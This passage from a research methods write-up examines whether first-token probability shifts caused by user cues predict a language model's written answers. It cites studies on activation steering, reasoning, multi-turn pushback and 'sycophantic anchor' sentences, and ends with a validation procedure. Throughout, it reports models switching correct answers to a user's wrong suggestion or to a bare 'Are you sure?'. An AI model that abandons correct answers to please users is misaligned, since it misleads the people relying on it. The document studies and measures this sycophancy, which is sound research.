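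A probability shift may fail to carry over to written answers because the intervention acts on a letter instead of on what the letter stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original assignment, steering raised the intended option's score relative to the alternative by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the effect on the original letters was between 3.00 and 4.13, but the effect on the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to +2.18.

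A cue that names a letter could have a similar effect. If "I think the answer is B" mostly makes the model more likely to output the letter B, the delta at the answer slot may be large, while a written answer that discusses Saturn and Jupiter by name may hardly change.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, nearly all the first-token probability is on words that begin prose. In one experiment, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to start its maths solutions with its twentieth choice of token instead of its first, and accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 85.4%. The first token gives little information about the final answer, so the probability of a written answer in the identity depends almost entirely on P(written = x | t), which a first-token reading doesn't measure.

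Feng and colleagues tested how reasoning changes the influence of a cue. They asked six models to answer directly or to reason step by step, and counted how often the final answer matched a wrong suggestion. The table covers questions the model had answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | User's guess, direct | User's guess, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
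|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |

Reasoning lowered the rate in five of the models and raised it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also changed comparisons in ways that measuring direct answers would not have predicted. Qwen2.5 followed the user's guess far more often than Claude when both answered directly, but less than half as often when both reasoned. In Llama-3.1, the user and the professor had almost the same influence on direct answers, but the user had more influence after reasoning.

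In the three open models, Feng and colleagues also compared the first-token logit of the answer given without the cue (the unbiased answer) with that of the answer given with it. Compared with the direct prompt, the prompt that requested reasoning shifted these logits towards the unbiased answer before the model had written any reasoning. So the first-token logits carry some information about the average effect, even when the model is unlikely to write an answer letter next.

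The probability shift is a less reliable guide to individual replies. The researchers divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and repeated the comparison along the way. In some replies, the model began by leaning toward the suggestion and moved away from it, while in others it began with the unbiased answer and moved toward the suggestion. Some movement toward the known ending was expected, because the researchers had sorted the replies by whether the direct and reasoned answers followed the suggestion. But the movement took place during the reasoning, after a first-token reading would have ended.

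Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tried to locate the sentences responsible. He tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions that each model could usually answer. A single added suggestion did not reliably change these models' answers, so he used longer conversations. Before each question, the user talked about a personal connection to the topic or uncertainty about it, then suggested a wrong answer.

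For each sentence in a model's reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 completions from the text just before it and 20 from the text just after it. If the share of correct answers was at least 50 percentage points lower with the sentence than without it, he called the sentence a sycophantic anchor. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the replies that agreed with the user contained a sentence with an effect this large, compared with 13% of the correct replies. The anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning.

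In one example, a user whose grandmother had lived in a village destroyed by a tsunami suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the events that occur at plate boundaries. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. Duszenko measured the probabilities of the two answers by adding "the answer is:" after each sentence of the model's response. The log-odds favoured the correct answer by 5.4 until the model mentioned the village, and then favoured the user's answer by 2.4, so a measurement taken before that sentence would have missed the shift.

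Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up as the model writes and is not fixed by the prompt. He found 1,462 "anchor" sentences in 509 replies, most of which had none, but the word "anchor" may suggest too much permanence. The net change in accuracy over one reply can't exceed 100 points, so a reply with several drops of 50 points must have recovered between them. The model's answer was still open to change after many of these sentences. One sampled reply is also weak evidence of what the model would usually write.

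Researchers need to sample several chains of reasoning per prompt to measure a cue's effect on a reasoning model, even if they read the final letters after an answer stem.

### Suggestions made after the model has answered

A probability shift measured on a single prompt may also fail to predict what happens later in a conversation. Yao and colleagues sent the sentence "I think the answer is X" either before the question or as the user's reply to the model's answer. When X was wrong and the sentence came before the question, the post-trained models switched to X on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the sentence came as a reply, they switched on 61% to 100%.

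Answers with a large lead rarely changed in the first turn but often changed in the second. On the fifth of questions with the largest leads, the first-turn flip rate fell to a few percent. In the second turn, every post-trained version of OLMo-2 switched all of these answers, and the tuned Mistral and Llama-3.1 models switched nearly all of them. The tuned Qwen2.5 switched only about a quarter.

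Even an objection that named no alternative, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", led the released models to abandon more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, abandoning 20% or less in nearly every group.

Both settings used the letter probabilities, so the gap between them comes from the position of the suggestion, not from a mismatch between first-token and written answers. Yao and colleagues interpret the second-turn behaviour as compliance with disagreement, because in several models it hardly depended on how confident the model had been in its answer. Predicting users' experience therefore requires neutral and biased prompts that reproduce the stage of the conversation at which the cue would appear, because even an accurate delta for the first turn is weak evidence about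 the second.

### Validating a delta on written replies

No general conversion exists between the first-token probability shift and the change in written answers, so a researcher has to compare the two for each model, prompt and cue. A random sample of the questions is enough for this comparison.

1. Choose the sample before looking at the deltas. Picking questions with large shifts would exaggerate the usual error or hide it.
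2. Generate complete replies under the neutral and the biased prompt, with the instructions, temperature and length limit that users would have. Leave out the answer stem unless the product uses one.
3. Record which option each reply finally chooses, with separate categories for refusals, replies that name no option and replies that were cut off.
4. For each question, subtract the target's share of written answers under the neutral prompt from its share under the biased prompt. Then subtract the probability delta from this written change, and calculate the mean difference and its standard error.
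5. Repeat the comparison for each cue and for questions with low and high option mass, because an average near zero can conceal errors in opposite directions.

Extracting the written answer needs particular care under the biased prompt, because a reply such as "Yes, that's right" chooses the user's option without naming it. A program that searches for letters would miss this answer, but would not make this error under the neutral prompt. Whoever labels such a reply has to see the cue. If a judge model labels the replies, people should check a sample of its labels from both conditions.

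Two of the studies above show ways to do that check. Gao and colleagues had three judge models score 918 replies. Two people who did not know the conditions also scored 180 of the replies, and a third person settled disagreements. Gao and colleagues chose these 180 in advance to cover every model, behaviour and steering strength. Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model on one test, and the average accuracy of each of the seven models they were evaluating changed by less than one point.

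The sample size needed depends on how much error the researcher can tolerate. Suppose the target's probability is near 0.2 without the cue and 0.3 with it, and the researcher samples five replies per prompt. Chance alone gives each question's written change a standard deviation of about 0.27. If real differences between the delta and the written change raise this to 0.31, the standard error over 200 questions is 0.022, and the 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. Spreading the same 2,000 replies over 1,000 questions, with one reply per prompt, would give a slightly smaller error. Several replies per question are more useful for finding where the delta fails to predict the written change.

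Sampling noise in the written changes lowers their correlation with the deltas even if the delta predicts the expected change perfectly, so the correlation can be misleading. On average, this noise does not affect the slope of a line that predicts the written change from the delta. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 indicate that the delta has the right scale. A slope of 0.6 means that each additional 10 points of delta correspond to only 6 points of change in the written answers.

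The top letter and the written answer can flip at similar rates but on different questions, so it also helps to count how many questions flip on both. Suppose that in a sample of 200, the cue flips both the top letter and the written answer on 20 questions, only the letter on 12, and only the written answer on 8. The flip rates are close, at 16% for the letter and 14% for the written answer, but the written answer stayed the same on 12 of the 32 questions where the letter flipped. The letter ranking would be acceptable for estimating how often the cue works but poor for identifying the questions where it works. If the replies are sampled, a second set under the neutral prompt shows how many written answers change without any cue.

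If the delta is consistently too large or too small, the sample can be used to correct it. Suppose the mean delta over 2,000 questions is 0.17, and in a random sample of 200 the written change averages 0.05 less than the delta. The corrected estimate is 0.12. With the standard error of 0.022 from above, its 95% interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.16, since the error in the mean delta over 2,000 questions adds very little. Survey statisticians call this method a difference estimator. It reduces the number of written replies needed only when the deltas are close to the written changes, and the correction applies only to the model, cue and prompt format that the sample covered.
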